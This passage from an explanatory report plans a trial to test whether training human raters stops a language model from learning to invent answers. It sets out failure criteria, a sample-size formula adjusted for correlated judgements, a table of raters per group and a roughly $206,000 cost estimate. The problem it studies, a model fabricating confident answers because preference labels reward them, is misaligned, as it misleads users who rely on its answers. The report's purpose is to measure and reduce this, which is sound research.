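Rater training would fail if a language model trained on labels from trained raters invented answers as often as one trained on labels from untrained raters. It would also fail if the model invented fewer answers only because it abstained more on questions it could have answered correctly. Either result would be a failure even if the raters' test scores improved, because the training is meant to change what the model learns.

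The raters' choices would help explain a failure. If they chose both fabricated and correct answers less often, the training would have made them more suspicious. If they chose well but the language model didn't improve, the problem would lie in the pairs, the reward model or the language model's later training. If untrained raters who searched did as well as trained raters who searched, a programme could pay for searches instead of courses.

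A small trial could also be inconclusive. If the estimated effect of training was a fall of three percentage points in how often labellers chose fabricated answers, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 13 points to a rise of seven, the trial would not show whether training helped.

### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose untrained raters choose a confident invention over an abstention 60% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50%, the level at which the break-even calculation says labels stop rewarding inventions. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements per group is

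n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is about 385 judgements per group.

Ten raters who judged 40 inventions each would provide 400 judgements, but these would not be independent. A rater who likes full citations will tend to choose them repeatedly. As with correlated votes, the researchers therefore need more judgements, and they multiply the required number by

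1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. With 40 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Each group then needs about 1,136 judgements, or 29 raters. The table shows how the number of raters per group changes with other assumptions.

| Fall to detect | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.20 |
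|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 5 | 13 | 21 | 38 |
| 60% to 50% | 10 | 29 | 48 | 85 |
| 60% to 55% | 39 | 113 | 188 | 337 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal rates of choosing inventions have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the real spread could easily be wider. In the earlier example, where 70 raters chose inventions 80% of the time and 30 chose them 20% of the time, the correlation would be about 0.32, and each group in the trial would need about 130 raters. The researchers should therefore run a small pilot to estimate the correlation before they fix the size of the trial.

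Giving each rater 80 inventions instead of 40 would reduce the number of raters needed per group only from 29 to 24, assuming a correlation of 0.05.

Twenty-nine raters per group may also be too few to detect the effect that training is likely to have. The earlier estimates suggested that a typical gain in detection would reduce choices of inventions by about six points, not ten. Detecting a fall of five points would take 113 raters per group. The trial also has to be able to detect whether training makes raters choose correct answers less often. With 29 raters per group, it could reliably detect a fall from 90% to 83% in those choices, but detecting a fall to 85% would take 51. Finding out whether training works better with checking than without it would take about 58 per group, even if the two effects differed by as much as ten points.

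The smallest version, with 29 raters in each of the six groups, would need 174 people. At the pay and speeds assumed in the earlier cost estimate, the first 120 pairs would cost about $113,000. The retest would add about $75,000 and rater training about $17,000, for a total of roughly $206,000 before model training. The three groups that check claims account for more than three-quarters of the labelling cost. A developer with less money could start with two groups that both check claims, one untrained and one with frame-of-reference training, and use the savings to recruit more people for each.
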